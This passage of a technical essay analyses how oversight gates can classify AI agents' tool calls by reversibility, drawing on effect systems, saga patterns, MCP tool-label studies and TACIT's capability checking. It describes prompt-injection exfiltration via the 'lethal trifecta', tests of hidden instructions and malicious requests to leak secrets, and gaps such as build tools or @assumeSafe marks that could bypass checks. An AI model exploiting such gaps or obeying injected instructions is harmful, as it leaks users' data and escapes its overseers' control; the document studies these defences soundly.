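**A later call can remove what an undo needs.** Suppose `delete_record` is exactly reversible because the company has a backup, and the agent then calls `purge_backups`. The purge looks harmless on its own because it changes no live data, but after both calls nobody can restore the record. An agent can also lose the permission it needs for an undo. If it saves a copy of a record, deletes the record and then gives up its own write access, it can no longer put the record back. An administrator still can, so the worst-step rule gives the right answer here only if each class also specifies who can perform the undo.

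**A time window closes.** Suppose the payment service lets the company cancel a refund for 60 minutes. The agent pays the refund at 10:00, and a person approves the deletion of the record at 10:45. Restoring the record takes an administrator 20 minutes, so a reversal that starts at 10:45 and goes in strict reverse order reaches the refund at 11:05, five minutes too late. Both calls were reversible or compensable when the agent made them. In general, if call *i* finishes at time *tᵢ*, its undo stays available for *wᵢ*, and undoing everything after it takes *uᵢ*, the reversal has to start by the earliest of the times *tᵢ* + *wᵢ* − *uᵢ*. (The company could also cancel the refund first, if the two undos commute.)

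An agent can read a customer's card number and then leak it in the address of a web page it requests. The worst-step rule rates this chain as harmless because neither call changes the company's data, but the request may disclose the number permanently.

In all three cases, the state *s* leaves out a relevant factor, whether the backup storage, the clock, or what the agent has learned. Adding these to *s* wouldn't fix the rule. Time can't be reversed, so every call would count as irreversible and the classes would be useless.

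The rule can also be too pessimistic. Deleting a record that has no backup is irreversible, but if the agent copies the record to an archive first, somebody can restore it.

### Why a union of effects loses the order

The archive example works only if the agent copies the record before deleting it. Lucassen's effects combine by union, so both orders get {READ *customers*, WRITE *archive*, WRITE *customers*}. The worst-step rule also gives both orders the same result, because the higher of two classes is the same whichever call came first.

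Gordon (2018), in *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems*, uses the term "commutative" for effect systems that ignore the order of effects, and notes that they suit many purposes. For example, Java's checked exceptions list the errors that a piece of code may raise, regardless of order. Effect systems that track order are called sequential, and they date back to at least 1993. Gordon's effect quantales are an attempt to describe what sequential systems have in common.

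An effect quantale has four parts. The last column shows that the worst-step rule is a simple example.

| Part | Meaning | In the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | The set of possible effects | Exactly reversible, compensable, irreversible |
| *x* ⊔ *y* (join) | The effect of a choice between *x* and *y* | The higher class |
| *x* ▷ *y* (sequence) | The effect of *x* followed by *y* | Also the higher class |
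| *I* (unit) | The effect of doing nothing | Exactly reversible |

The parts have to obey these laws:

- The order and grouping of a join don't matter, and *x* ⊔ *x* = *x*.
- The grouping of a sequence doesn't matter, so (*x* ▷ *y*) ▷ *z* = *x* ▷ (*y* ▷ *z*), and *I* ▷ *x* = *x* = *x* ▷ *I*.
- Sequencing distributes over joins, so *x* ▷ (*y* ⊔ *z*) = (*x* ▷ *y*) ⊔ (*x* ▷ *z*), and likewise on the other side.

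In a quantale, *x* ▷ *y* need not equal *y* ▷ *x*, so the order of effects can be preserved. The distributive law applies when, for example, an agent pays a refund by card or by cheque and then sends a notice. Under this law, the effect is the same whether the programmer writes the notice once, after the choice, or at the end of each branch.

The notation *x* ⊑ *y* means that *x* ⊔ *y* = *y*, so *y* allows at least as much as *x*. If *c* ⊑ *d*, then *b* ▷ *d* = *b* ▷ (*c* ⊔ *d*) = (*b* ▷ *c*) ⊔ (*b* ▷ *d*), so *b* ▷ *c* ⊑ *b* ▷ *d*. The same holds for the left operand. A tool author who overstates an effect may therefore cause a needless prompt but can't make a chain look safer than it is.

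Joins and sequences may also be undefined, so a checker can reject those combinations. Gordon and Yun (2023), in *Error Localization for Sequential Effect Systems (Extended Version)*, describe a system for locks that a program can't acquire twice. One acquire followed by another has no defined effect, so a program that tries it fails the check. The same system works for databases that don't allow one transaction inside another.

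Gordon and Yun also use an operation called a residual. If the calls so far have effect *x* and the whole chain has a limit *z*, the residual *x* \ *z* describes what the remaining calls may do. If it is undefined, no continuation can stay within the limit, and the checker can report an error immediately. A machine-checked proof shows that checking early in this way accepts exactly the same programs as a single check at the end. This would suit a gate, which can't wait for the complete chain because an agent often picks its next call only after seeing the last result.

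Graded monads, which Shin-ya Katsumata studied in 2014, are a more abstract way to describe how effects combine. A monad is a standard way to represent computations with effects and run them in sequence. A graded monad also gives each computation a grade from a partially ordered monoid, which is a set with an ordering, an associative multiplication and a unit (*Category-Graded Algebraic Theories and Effect Handlers*, 2022). If a computation with grade *e* runs before one with grade *f*, the result has grade *e* · *f*. According to Gordon and Yun, graded monads and effect quantales differ mainly in the distributive laws they assume. *Unifying graded and parameterised monads* (Orchard, Wadler and Eades, 2020) generalises graded monads so that they too can rule out some combinations. The difference is small for a gate, since either approach amounts to a set of labels and a table for combining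 them.

### Movers and atomicity

Flanagan and Qadeer (2003), in *Types for Atomicity*, provide a well-known table of this kind. Their effect system checks whether a piece of code is atomic, in the sense that it gives the same result as if no other thread (another part of the program running at the same time) had acted in the middle. (This differs from Gray's all-or-nothing atomicity.)

One of their examples is a bank account that holds 10 dollars. To withdraw 10, a thread locks the account, reads the balance and unlocks it. Another thread then deposits 10. The first thread locks the account again, compares the old balance of 10 with the requested 10, and sets the balance to 0. The deposit is lost, although the threads never accessed the balance at the same time. An agent can make the same mistake if it reads a balance, waits for approval and then acts on the old figure.

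The system builds on Richard Lipton's theory of movers from 1975. An action is a right mover if it can swap places with any action of another thread that comes right after it, without changing the resulting state. Acquiring a lock is a right mover. A left mover can swap with any such action that comes right before it, as releasing a lock can. Each piece of code gets one of five labels:

- **B**: it moves both ways, like an update to data that a lock protects.
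- **R**: it moves right.
- **L**: it moves left.
- **A**: it is atomic but may not move either way.
- **⊤**: it may not be atomic.

The next table gives the label for the row's code followed by the column's code.

| First ↓, then → | B | R | L | A | ⊤ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | B | R | L | A | ⊤ |
| **R** | R | R | A | A | ⊤ |
| **L** | L | ⊤ | L | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| **A** | A | ⊤ | A | ⊤ | ⊤ |
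| **⊤** | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |

A correct deposit acquires a lock (R), reads the balance (B), writes the new balance (B) and releases the lock (L). R followed by B is R, so the sequence is still R after the read and the write. R followed by L is A, so the deposit is atomic. The faulty withdrawal consists of two atomic parts, and A followed by A is ⊤, so the withdrawal as a whole is not atomic.

R followed by L is atomic (A), but L followed by R isn't, because other threads can act between releasing one lock and acquiring the next. Taking the join would give A in both orders. Unlike in Lucassen's system, repetition also matters, so a loop that repeats an atomic step is labeled ⊤.

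The table accepts code that consists of right movers, then at most one atomic action, then left movers. This pattern is sufficient for atomicity but not necessary. *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions (Extended Version)* (2026) shows that no rule based only on mover labels can recognise every group of actions that is safe to treat as atomic.

Flanagan and Qadeer assume that the labels of the basic operations are correct. According to *Dynamic Reductions for Model Checking Concurrent Software* (2016), an action whose movement is unknown can always be safely treated as one that doesn't move. A tool from another company may need the more cautious label ⊤. Trofimov and Novikov point out that booking a flight is a single step for the caller but a workflow for the airline.

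### Compensable steps, one pivot, then retriable steps

Transaction researchers developed a similar pattern for recovering from failures. A chain is safe if its compensable steps come first, then at most one pivot, then only retriable steps. After any failure, the system can either compensate for the completed steps or finish the remaining ones.

Cloud developers still use this rule. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the pivot the "point of no return" and requires the steps after it to be idempotent. It defines the pivot more loosely than the original research did, since the pivot can also be the last compensable step or the first retriable one.

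The two patterns match closely. In the composition table, replace each mover label with its counterpart:

| Atomicity label | Counterpart in recovery |
|---|---|
| B | Compensable and retriable |
| R | Compensable only |
| L | Retriable only |
| A | A pivot, or a safe chain that includes a point of no return |
| ⊤ | A chain that may get stuck halfway |

Every entry in the composition table remains correct. For example, a compensable step followed by a retriable one is safe. In the opposite order, the chain gets stuck if the compensable step fails permanently, because nobody can undo the retriable step before it. Two pivots in a row are unsafe, just as two atomic actions in a row are not atomic. Flanagan and Qadeer call an atomic block "committed" once only left movers remain, and one of their guarantees holds only if the block can then finish.

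The guarantees differ, however, because atomicity protects a chain from interference by others and the transaction rule protects it from its own failures. Two transfers from a bank account that nobody else can use may be atomic in the first sense, but the second can still fail after the first has gone through. The account closure can satisfy the transaction rule even if a customer sees the account suspended halfway through. *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) therefore adds a separate criterion to ensure that other transactions see consistent data.

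Someone can call an action compensable as long as they know how to make up for it, but to call it a mover, they have to compare it with everything that others might do at the same time.

### Where the approval belongs

Suppose an agent closing an account is deciding whether to pay the refund before or after sending the notice. As before, reading the record and suspending the account are compensable and retriable, and the refund is the pivot. The notice and the deletion are retriable but not compensable, assuming the company doesn't accept an apology as compensation and keeps no copy of the record.

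| Refund first | Chain so far | Notice first | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | Compensable and retriable | `read_record` | Compensable and retriable |
| `suspend_account` | Compensable and retriable | `suspend_account` | Compensable and retriable |
| `issue_refund` | Safe, past the pivot | `send_notice` | Retriable only |
| `send_notice` | Safe, past the pivot | `issue_refund` | Unsafe |
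| `delete_record` | Safe, past the pivot | `delete_record` | Unsafe |

If the refund fails in the second order, the customer has already received an email confirming the closure. The company can't recall the email, and retrying the refund won't help if the customer has cancelled the card. In the first order, the company learns about the card before doing anything permanent.

Even the first order is unsafe if a legal block can prevent the deletion, because then the deletion isn't retriable. The agent can fix this by checking for a block before it pays the refund. More generally, Microsoft advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded.

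An approval prompt is also a step in the chain. It changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo, but it isn't retriable because the person may refuse. That makes it compensable only, and according to the table, such a step can come before the pivot but not after it. The approval should therefore come immediately before the refund and cover the refund, the notice and the deletion together. If each irreversible call has its own prompt, a person may approve the refund and then refuse the deletion, which leaves the closure half finished.

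There are several qualifications:

- If approvals take hours, the company may prefer to ask before the suspension too. A suspension is compensable, but it can still cost a shop a day's trade.
- The customer's credit may change while the agent waits for approval, as in the withdrawal example. Microsoft recommends rereading values before an update and restarting if they have changed. A refund tool could take the approved amount as an argument and return an error if the credit no longer matches.
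- An agent that chooses its steps as it goes can't list them all in advance. In that case the reviewer could approve a limit on the remaining steps, such as one notice to this customer and the deletion of this record, and the gate could check each call against it.
- The rule prevents half-finished chains, not mistakes. If the agent is about to delete the wrong customer's record after paying the refund, a half-finished closure is much the better outcome, and a late prompt is worth having.

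### Several agents at once

Suppose a second agent gives the same customer 50 dollars of goodwill credit while the first is closing the account. If the credit arrives before the first agent reads the balance, the customer gets a refund of 150 dollars. If it arrives after the refund but before the deletion, the 50 dollars disappear with the record, even though both agents did their jobs correctly.

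The order wouldn't matter if the two agents' calls commuted. But commutativity is a property of a pair of calls, so a label on a single tool can't express it. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the shared resource has to declare which calls commute, because instructions to one agent can't settle this. Ten tools that touch the same records make 55 pairs, counting each tool paired with itself. Footprints avoid listing every pair, but they produce some false conflicts.

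Whether two calls commute can also depend on the state. Two withdrawals of $40 commute if the account holds $100, since both succeed in either order. If it holds $60 and can't go negative, only the first succeeds. Patrick O'Neil described a database technique for such cases, called escrow, in 1986.

If two agents' changes conflict and at least one can be undone, the system can repair the conflict afterward by undoing that change and applying it again on top of the other. If both changes are irreversible, the system has to prevent the conflict by ordering the calls before they run. Trofimov and Novikov describe CoAgent, a 2026 system that combines these approaches. It reorders calls to avoid some conflicts, uses registered inverses to repair others, and holds irreversible calls back until earlier calls have committed.

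A simpler method is what Microsoft calls a semantic lock, a mark on the data showing that an update is in progress. In the account closure, the "suspended" status could act as the lock, but only if the goodwill tool checks it before adding credit.

### The lethal trifecta

Reading private data and then sending an outgoing message is especially dangerous when an attacker can influence the agent. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a server that reads calendars, and a tool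 that runs code on the user's computer.

The protocol's maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server, because users often combine tools from several servers. For instance, whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do.

A client could detect the trifecta by labeling each tool with the capabilities it provides and taking the union of the labels across all available tools. It would warn the user if the union contained all three capabilities. This check is simple, but it would flag almost any useful email assistant. Searching a mailbox provides both private data and untrusted content, since anybody can send an email, and replying provides the third capability.

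Tracking the order of calls allows a more precise rule. Suppose an agent posts a message to a business partner, reads a web page and looks up a customer. The message can contain the customer's details only if the agent posts it after the lookup. A gate could therefore let outgoing messages through until the agent has read both private data and untrusted content in the session, and require approval from then on.

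Waghmare and Sufi's session guard applies a stricter version of this rule. Once a session has read data, the guard classifies any call that could send data out as R4, their irreversible class, unless every destination is on an approved list. This applies even if the session has read no untrusted content, so it also covers an agent that leaks data by mistake.

A chain of calls can extend beyond one session. An agent may save private data in a file and send it out in a later session, or one agent may summarise a mailbox in a shared document that another agent then posts online. A gate that checks each session separately would miss both leaks unless the labels stay attached to the data.

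Individual tools also still need labels so that the gate can identify which calls read private data and which can send it out. The session argument applies mainly to disclosure. Deleting the only copy of a record is irreversible whatever other tools the agent has.

### Which of these ideas agents already use

Developers have applied the older and simpler ideas to agents, often in a weakened form:

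| Idea | Use with agents |
|---|---|
| Unordered effects and footprints | EffectWorld, where Kovalenko and Redchych check reordered calls by replaying them, not by proof |
| Compensation in reverse order | SagaLLM and RAC |
| Irreversible calls last | Atomix and Cordon, although Atomix may release several irreversible calls in a row |
| Reordering and registered inverses | CoAgent |
| Highest effect sets the class; earlier reads affect later calls | Waghmare and Sufi's classifier and session guard |
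| Movers, effect quantales and graded monads | No application evident |

Movers and effect quantales have been useful for ordinary programs. Flanagan and Qadeer's rules exposed a method in Java's standard `Vector` class that could fail if another thread changed the vector at the wrong moment, and Gordon and Yun built a checker for Java. But none of the six agent runtimes that Trofimov and Novikov compare appears to use either technique, though somebody may have applied them elsewhere. The session guard already resembles a sequential effect system, since it rates the same call differently depending on what came before.

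Adding the composition table to a gate would take very little code, because the gate only has to store one label for the chain so far and look up the next. Getting a label for each tool is harder, because none of the four MCP hints indicates whether a call is compensable or will eventually succeed. A cautious gate would therefore have to treat every call that may change something as a pivot, and the table classifies any chain with two such calls as unsafe.

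## What static analysis can and cannot infer about real APIs

When a gate has no labels for its tools, static analysis might be able to infer them from the tools' code without running it. The type checkers described earlier are one form of static analysis, but they start from declared effects for the basic operations, and few tool authors have declared much. An analyser for real APIs would have to work out what `delete_record` does from the code behind it.

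### Soundness and precision

Let *E* be the set of effects that a tool can have in some run, and *R* the set that an analyser reports. The analysis is sound if *E* ⊆ *R* for every tool, so it never misses an effect that can occur. The fewer other effects *R* contains, the more precise the analysis is. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., 2015) describes the two properties in much the same way, and notes that users expect soundness by default and want as much precision as they can get.

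Studies usually measure an analyser by its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases that it reports. A sound analyser has a recall of 100%, though reaching that figure on a test sample doesn't prove that an analyser is sound. Smaragdakis (2016) pointed out in a talk that people typically use "sound" in nearly the opposite sense for an analysis that runs the program, meaning that it warns only of true bugs.

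No analyser can be both sound and perfectly precise for all programs. Suppose somebody had one that always gave the right answer to the question "can this tool delete a record?" Take any program *p* that leaves customer data alone, and build this tool:

```
run(p)
delete_record(7)
```

The tool deletes the record if and only if *p* finishes. An analyser that could determine whether the tool deletes the record could therefore determine whether *p* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *p*. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour except those that all programs have or none do. The theorem therefore applies to whether a program can write to the database.

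A sound analyser must therefore report "may write" for some tools that never write. If it cleared every tool that never writes and no tool that can, it would be exact, which is impossible. Letting it answer "don't know" doesn't help, because a cautious gate has to treat that answer as "may write".

The theorem describes the worst case. Real tools have finite memory and time limits, so their behaviour is decidable in principle, though nobody could try every state. Many are also only a few lines long, and an analyser can get those exactly right. An overseer cares about how often the analyser over-reports.

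An analyser that labelled every tool irreversible without reading any code would be sound but useless. Its label would be correct for about 8 in 1,000 of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and the gate would again require confirmation for every call.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of a similar policy. They paired destructive tools from the official MCP registry with 25 open-source applications that run agents. By default, in 60.7% of the pairs, the call ran without enforced human approval. That figure would drop to 5.4% if every application asked for approval before calling any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. But for tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs with a prompt would also rise, from 32.5% to 82.6%.

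### Effects that the code doesn't show

An analyser has to over-report more when it can't read all the code that determines a tool's behaviour. With a remote tool, for example, the client has access only to the request and the reply. In an August 2026 census of the registry, Kraishan (2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) obtained source code for 14,353 of 21,643 servers, which left about a third with no source to analyse. Even when a company publishes its code, a client can't confirm that the remote server runs that version.

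Finding the tools in the code is another problem. Analysers for web applications look for explicit markers that connect an address to a function. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), these analysers often miss MCP tools because developers register and dispatch them in many ways.

SQL, the standard database language, can hide a write behind a word that suggests reading. Both of these commands begin with SELECT:

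```
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 7
SELECT close_account(7)
```

The first looks up a name. The second runs `close_account`, a function stored in the database that may delete the record. Waghmare and Sufi therefore advise that any rule for lowering a call's class should match a narrowly defined safe form. Checking a command for dangerous keywords isn't enough.

A database can also run its own instructions, called triggers, when data changes. The code of `suspend_account` may contain one command that changes a status field, but a trigger on that field may then cancel the customer's open orders. Similarly, a webhook sends a message to another company's system when an event occurs. Neither appears in the tool's code, and an administrator can add one without telling the tool's author.

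One extra word can change what a shell command does. `find . -name "*.tmp"` lists temporary files, but adding `-delete` at the end removes them. If a tool passes the agent's text to a shell, a sound analyser must assume that the tool can do anything the shell can. Options can also change the effects of simpler tools. While preparing ratings for Waghmare and Sufi's registry, an AI assistant proposed the "no effect" class for a browser search tool, overlooking an option that saves the output to a file.

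Reflection lets a program choose which code to run by name. In Java, `Class.forName(str)` loads the class named in the string `str`. Smaragdakis says it would be too imprecise for an analyser to return all possible classes for such a call. An MCP server might similarly take an action's name from the agent and run the function with that name. If that function deletes something, the deletion does not appear in the source code next to the call that triggers it.

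The same code can also behave differently in two installations. `issue_refund` might move no money with a test key, but it pays the customer with a live one. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, makes the general point that source code can't show how a particular server is configured or what access controls it enforces.

A correctly inferred label may be wrong a month later. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. Of these, 51.1% had changed what they advertised in the registry, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning that a description or destination changed but the identifiers didn't. In 370 cases the server's remote address moved to a different host. Many of these changes are probably harmless, such as a clearer description or a new hosting provider. However, the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check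 whether a tool's behaviour changed.

Finally, some tools are language models. Suppose `tidy_record` passes a customer's record to a model that selects the corrections and can call other tools to make them. The code is the same every time, but the model may fix a misspelt street on one call and delete a supposed duplicate on the next. Trofimov and Novikov observe that repeating a nondeterministic call can produce a different effect, not just a second copy of the first. A sound analyser would have to report every effect of every tool that the inner model can call.

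### Soundiness

Researchers who analyse ordinary software have faced most of these obstacles for decades, and in practice they accept some unsoundness. *In Defense of Soundiness* argues that every practical whole-program analysis tool that claims to be precise and fast enough for large programs is unsound. Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it over-approximates most of a language but deliberately leaves out a few features that experts know to be difficult, such as reflection. They want researchers to state which features they have left out.

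Smaragdakis, who co-wrote the manifesto, adds that a proof of soundness for a simplified model of a language usually fails for the full language. He describes an alternative called empirical soundness, in which researchers measure how much an analysis misses and try to bring that close to zero.

A soundy label could be useful to an overseer if it came with its exceptions, for example "read-only, provided that the customer table has no triggers". The company's database administrator can check that condition in a minute. Without the condition, the label would be just another unverified hint. Soundy analysis also protects much better against honest mistakes than against malice, because someone who wants to hide a deletion can put it in a feature the analysis ignores.

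### Comparing MCP code with its descriptions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked whether tools do what their descriptions promise. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program, DCIChecker, works in three steps:

1. It gathers the tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations, such as network requests.
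2. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent.
3. If the two answers differ, a third prompt weighs the reasons given for each.

The researchers then checked 400 of the results by hand.

| Question to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Are they inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
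| Both, with the third prompt when needed | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Depending only on how the question was worded, the model either missed half the problems or found them all but raised more false alarms. An overseer who cares most about missed effects might reasonably prefer the wording in the second row.

DCIChecker found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools, or 9.9% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one. About a quarter of these tools, roughly 470, mainly had undeclared side effects. One was described as saving code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions. Another was described as converting a PDF on the user's computer, but it uploaded the PDF to an outside service. The remaining three-quarters mostly did less than described or something different, which can be just as serious for a gate. One trading tool was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting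 an order, but its code submitted the order immediately.

DCIChecker's recall on the whole collection is probably lower than 97.5%. The researchers drew half of their 400 tools from those DCIChecker had flagged, although it had flagged only about one in nine of the tools it checked. They found inconsistencies in 5 of the 200 tools it had passed. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 15,100 tools that passed, DCIChecker missed about 380, and its recall is closer to 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on five cases. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare with the code.

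Clients see annotations as well as descriptions. The better evidence on annotations comes from Yao and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 repositories from the registry. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The researchers' extraction program used simple rules, searching for telltale verbs, annotations, confirmation code and descriptions. In 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, it missed 83% of the destructive ones. Language models that read the code did much better. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon independently labelled the same 366 flagged tools and agreed on 89%. Claude Opus 5.5 reread the code to settle the rest.

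Two people then labelled 60 of the tools independently of the models. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless. This is the right direction to err for a gate. But 56 tools are too few to show that models never miss a destructive one, and the rules had already flagged these tools as suspicious, so the test provides little evidence about dangerous tools that look harmless.

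This study also partly shows how often the hints are misleading, which the registry census couldn't determine. The 5.4% of pairs that would still run without approval under the cautious policy involve destructive tools that their authors declared read-only or non-destructive. Counting the tools that the rules missed, the share is at least 10.6% across all 41 applications and software kits in the study. Not every such label is an error; "non-destructive", for example, is correct for `send_notice` under MCP's schema.

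When a tool's source code is unavailable, a model can still guess the tool's properties from its description. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used this approach to label the risk that outside content could manipulate an agent through a tool. Across 97 tools, the system's labels agreed on average 69.8% of the time with those of people who had read the source code. This risk differs from irreversibility, but the result gives some idea of how much a description leaves out.

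Pattern matching has the same weakness in security scanning as in Yao and colleagues' work. Kraishan checked 294 of a scanner's findings by hand and found that 56% were real. Precision was 93% for dependencies not fixed to a version, which a scanner can recognise from a single line, but only 17% for command injection, which depends on whether text later reaches a shell. Most questions about a tool's effects are closer to the command injection case.

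### Programs that a checker can follow

All of these methods try to infer effects from code that wasn't written to be analysed. Alternatively, the agent can write its actions as a program in a language designed for checking. The checker can then be sound for the agent's program, as long as the underlying library does what its types declare.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, TACIT, built on the programming language Scala 3. TACIT relies on capabilities, which are program values that give access to a resource, such as an open file or a network connection. Code that doesn't hold the capability can't use the resource.

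Capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, tracks capabilities in types. The type `String -> String` describes a function that takes text, returns text and uses no capability. A function of type `String ->{out} String` may also use the capability `out`. The names in braces are the function's capture set, an upper bound on the capabilities it can use. This set serves the same purpose as the latent effect in Lucassen's system, but lists program variables rather than regions of memory.

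Earlier effect systems often required programmers to add declarations throughout their code. To test whether capture checking avoids this, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues applied it to Scala's standard collections library in *What's in the Box* (2025). They had to change fewer than 5% of the library's about 30,000 lines.

With TACIT, an agent sends a short Scala program in place of a series of tool calls. The compiler checks it, and TACIT runs it only if it passes. Sensitive data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, whose `map` method applies a function to the contents without revealing them. Suppose `out` is a file that the agent may write to, and the agent needs the last four digits of a customer's card number:

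```
val card: Classified[String] = readClassified("card.txt")

card.map(s => s.takeRight(4))         // accepted
card.map(s => { out.write(s); s })    // rejected
```

`map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set. The first function shortens the text and uses no capability, so it passes. The second copies the card number into the file, so its type is `String ->{out} String`. Its capture set contains `out`, and the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. The four digits from the first call stay in their wrapper. If the agent prints them, it gets asterisks, while the user sees the real digits on a separate channel.

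The agent has to write in Scala's safe mode, which forbids reflection and unchecked type conversions. TACIT thus removes some of the obstacles to analysis by forbidding the code that causes them. Rice's theorem still applies, so the compiler would reject a function even if it writes to `out` only in a branch that never runs. Such a rejection does little harm, because the agent gets an error message and can try again without interrupting anyone. On a customer-service benchmark, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed a retry, depending on the model and task type, and the agent usually succeeded within one or two more attempts.

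### What TACIT's experiments measured

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets and measured how often the agent's output contained no secrets. In 120 trials, the agent had an ordinary task and encountered hidden instructions to leak something. In 11 more, the user tried to get the secrets through the request itself. They ran each trial twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets in plain text.

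| Model | Trials | No leak, wrapped | No leak, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with hidden instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with hidden instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

The type system should guarantee the wrapped results, so they mainly confirm that these attacks found no hole in the implementation. The plain-text column is more informative. Hidden instructions rarely worked even without protection, and most of the benefit of wrapping comes from the 11 malicious requests, which is a small sample. The benefit is still large for the weaker model, which leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 when unprotected.

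The protection didn't prevent useful work. With wrapped secrets, Sonnet completed 99.2% of its tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, and both completed more than they did with plain text. On the customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when calling tools directly. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

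### The trust that remains

TACIT's guarantee assumes that the compiler, the capability library and the software that runs the checked program are all correct. A library's author can also mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions of safe mode. The author may have good reason to do this, for example when a module caches earlier results in a way that no other code can observe. Lucassen saw no way to verify this kind of benevolent side effect by machine, and with `@assumeSafe`, the library's author takes responsibility for it.

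A mistaken `@assumeSafe` mark would undermine the checks. If somebody wrapped `delete_record` in an `@assumeSafe` module and gave it a type with no capabilities, the compiler would let an agent delete a record inside `map`. This is the same problem as false declarations, but it is confined to much less code, which a person can review. The shared library has about 1,000 lines, and the wrappers for each customer-service domain have a few hundred.

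Static analysis doesn't cover programs that the agent starts outside Scala. For these, TACIT can only check the command against a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security matters. Their examples of commands to permit include `sbt`, Scala's build tool. But `sbt` runs whatever build instructions the project contains, so an agent that is also allowed to edit those instructions could use it to run almost anything.

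Wrapping a remote service doesn't let static analysis inspect it. For example, types can control which code may call `cancelReservation`, one of the benchmark's wrapped tools, but they can't establish whether the airline would reinstate the booking.

### Classifying capabilities

A capture set lists individual capabilities, so a programmer can't use it to exclude a whole category, such as everything that sends messages. *Classifying Capabilities* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to do this in Scala. Each kind of capability gets a tag, called a classifier, from a tree that programmers can extend. `.only[C]` keeps the capabilities under the tag *C*, and `.except[C]` removes them.

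Their examples come from ordinary programming. A function that starts work on another thread can bar that work from using any capability tied to the original thread. The compiler then accepts work that reads a file but rejects work that throws an exception, because exceptions depend on the thread where they started.

An overseer could use the same mechanism for reversibility. Suppose a library defined a tag called `Irreversible` and a function for unattended work:

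```
trait Irreversible extends Classifier, SharedCapability
def runUnattended(task: () ->{any.except[Irreversible]} Unit)
```

If the mail capability carried the tag, the compiler would reject any unattended task that could send an email, however deep in the code the sending happened. A task that only moved calendar events would pass. The rule would also cover irreversible capabilities added later, as long as they carried the tag.

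Pham and colleagues proved type safety and effect safety in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. This checking is justified because, according to Xu and colleagues, earlier attempts to extend capture checking had several soundness errors. However, the theorems apply to a small mathematical model of the language, not to the Scala compiler itself. They also can't guarantee that somebody tagged the mail capability correctly.

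Each kind of capability has only one tag of its own, plus the tags above it in the tree, so properties that vary independently, such as irreversible and idempotent, don't fit well. The tags are also fixed when the program compiles, so a refund that the company can cancel for an hour would need either the cautious tag or two separate capabilities.

### Running the tool to see what happens

Testing avoids many of the obstacles to reading code. If a tester runs `suspend_account` on a full copy of the company's database and compares the data before and after, the cancelled orders show up, whether a trigger, a setting or an overlooked line of code cancelled them.

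*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares pattern matching with sandboxed execution on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Pattern matching detected risky capabilities in two. Running the servers in a sandbox with hostile inputs, while monitoring file, network and system activity, detected risky capabilities in all nine. The seven that pattern matching missed were all in JavaScript, which the matcher didn't support, so the totals overstate how one-sided the comparison is. None of the nine servers was harmless, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score despite having different flaws, which may mean that the monitor was detecting something most JavaScript servers do.

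Running a tool can reveal whether it discloses data, as well as whether it changes data. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system that runs a tool in a sandbox and checks whether text from files, settings or the call's arguments appears in the tool's output to the model.

Testing's main weakness is that it covers only the inputs somebody tried. A tool that deletes records only when its `force` option is on will look harmless in a test that leaves the option off. Tests can therefore prove that a tool is able to delete records, but they can't rule it out, however many runs pass without a deletion. Testing also needs a safe copy of whatever the tool changes, and a company can't copy its payment provider. The provider may offer a test mode, but the company has to trust that it behaves like the live service.

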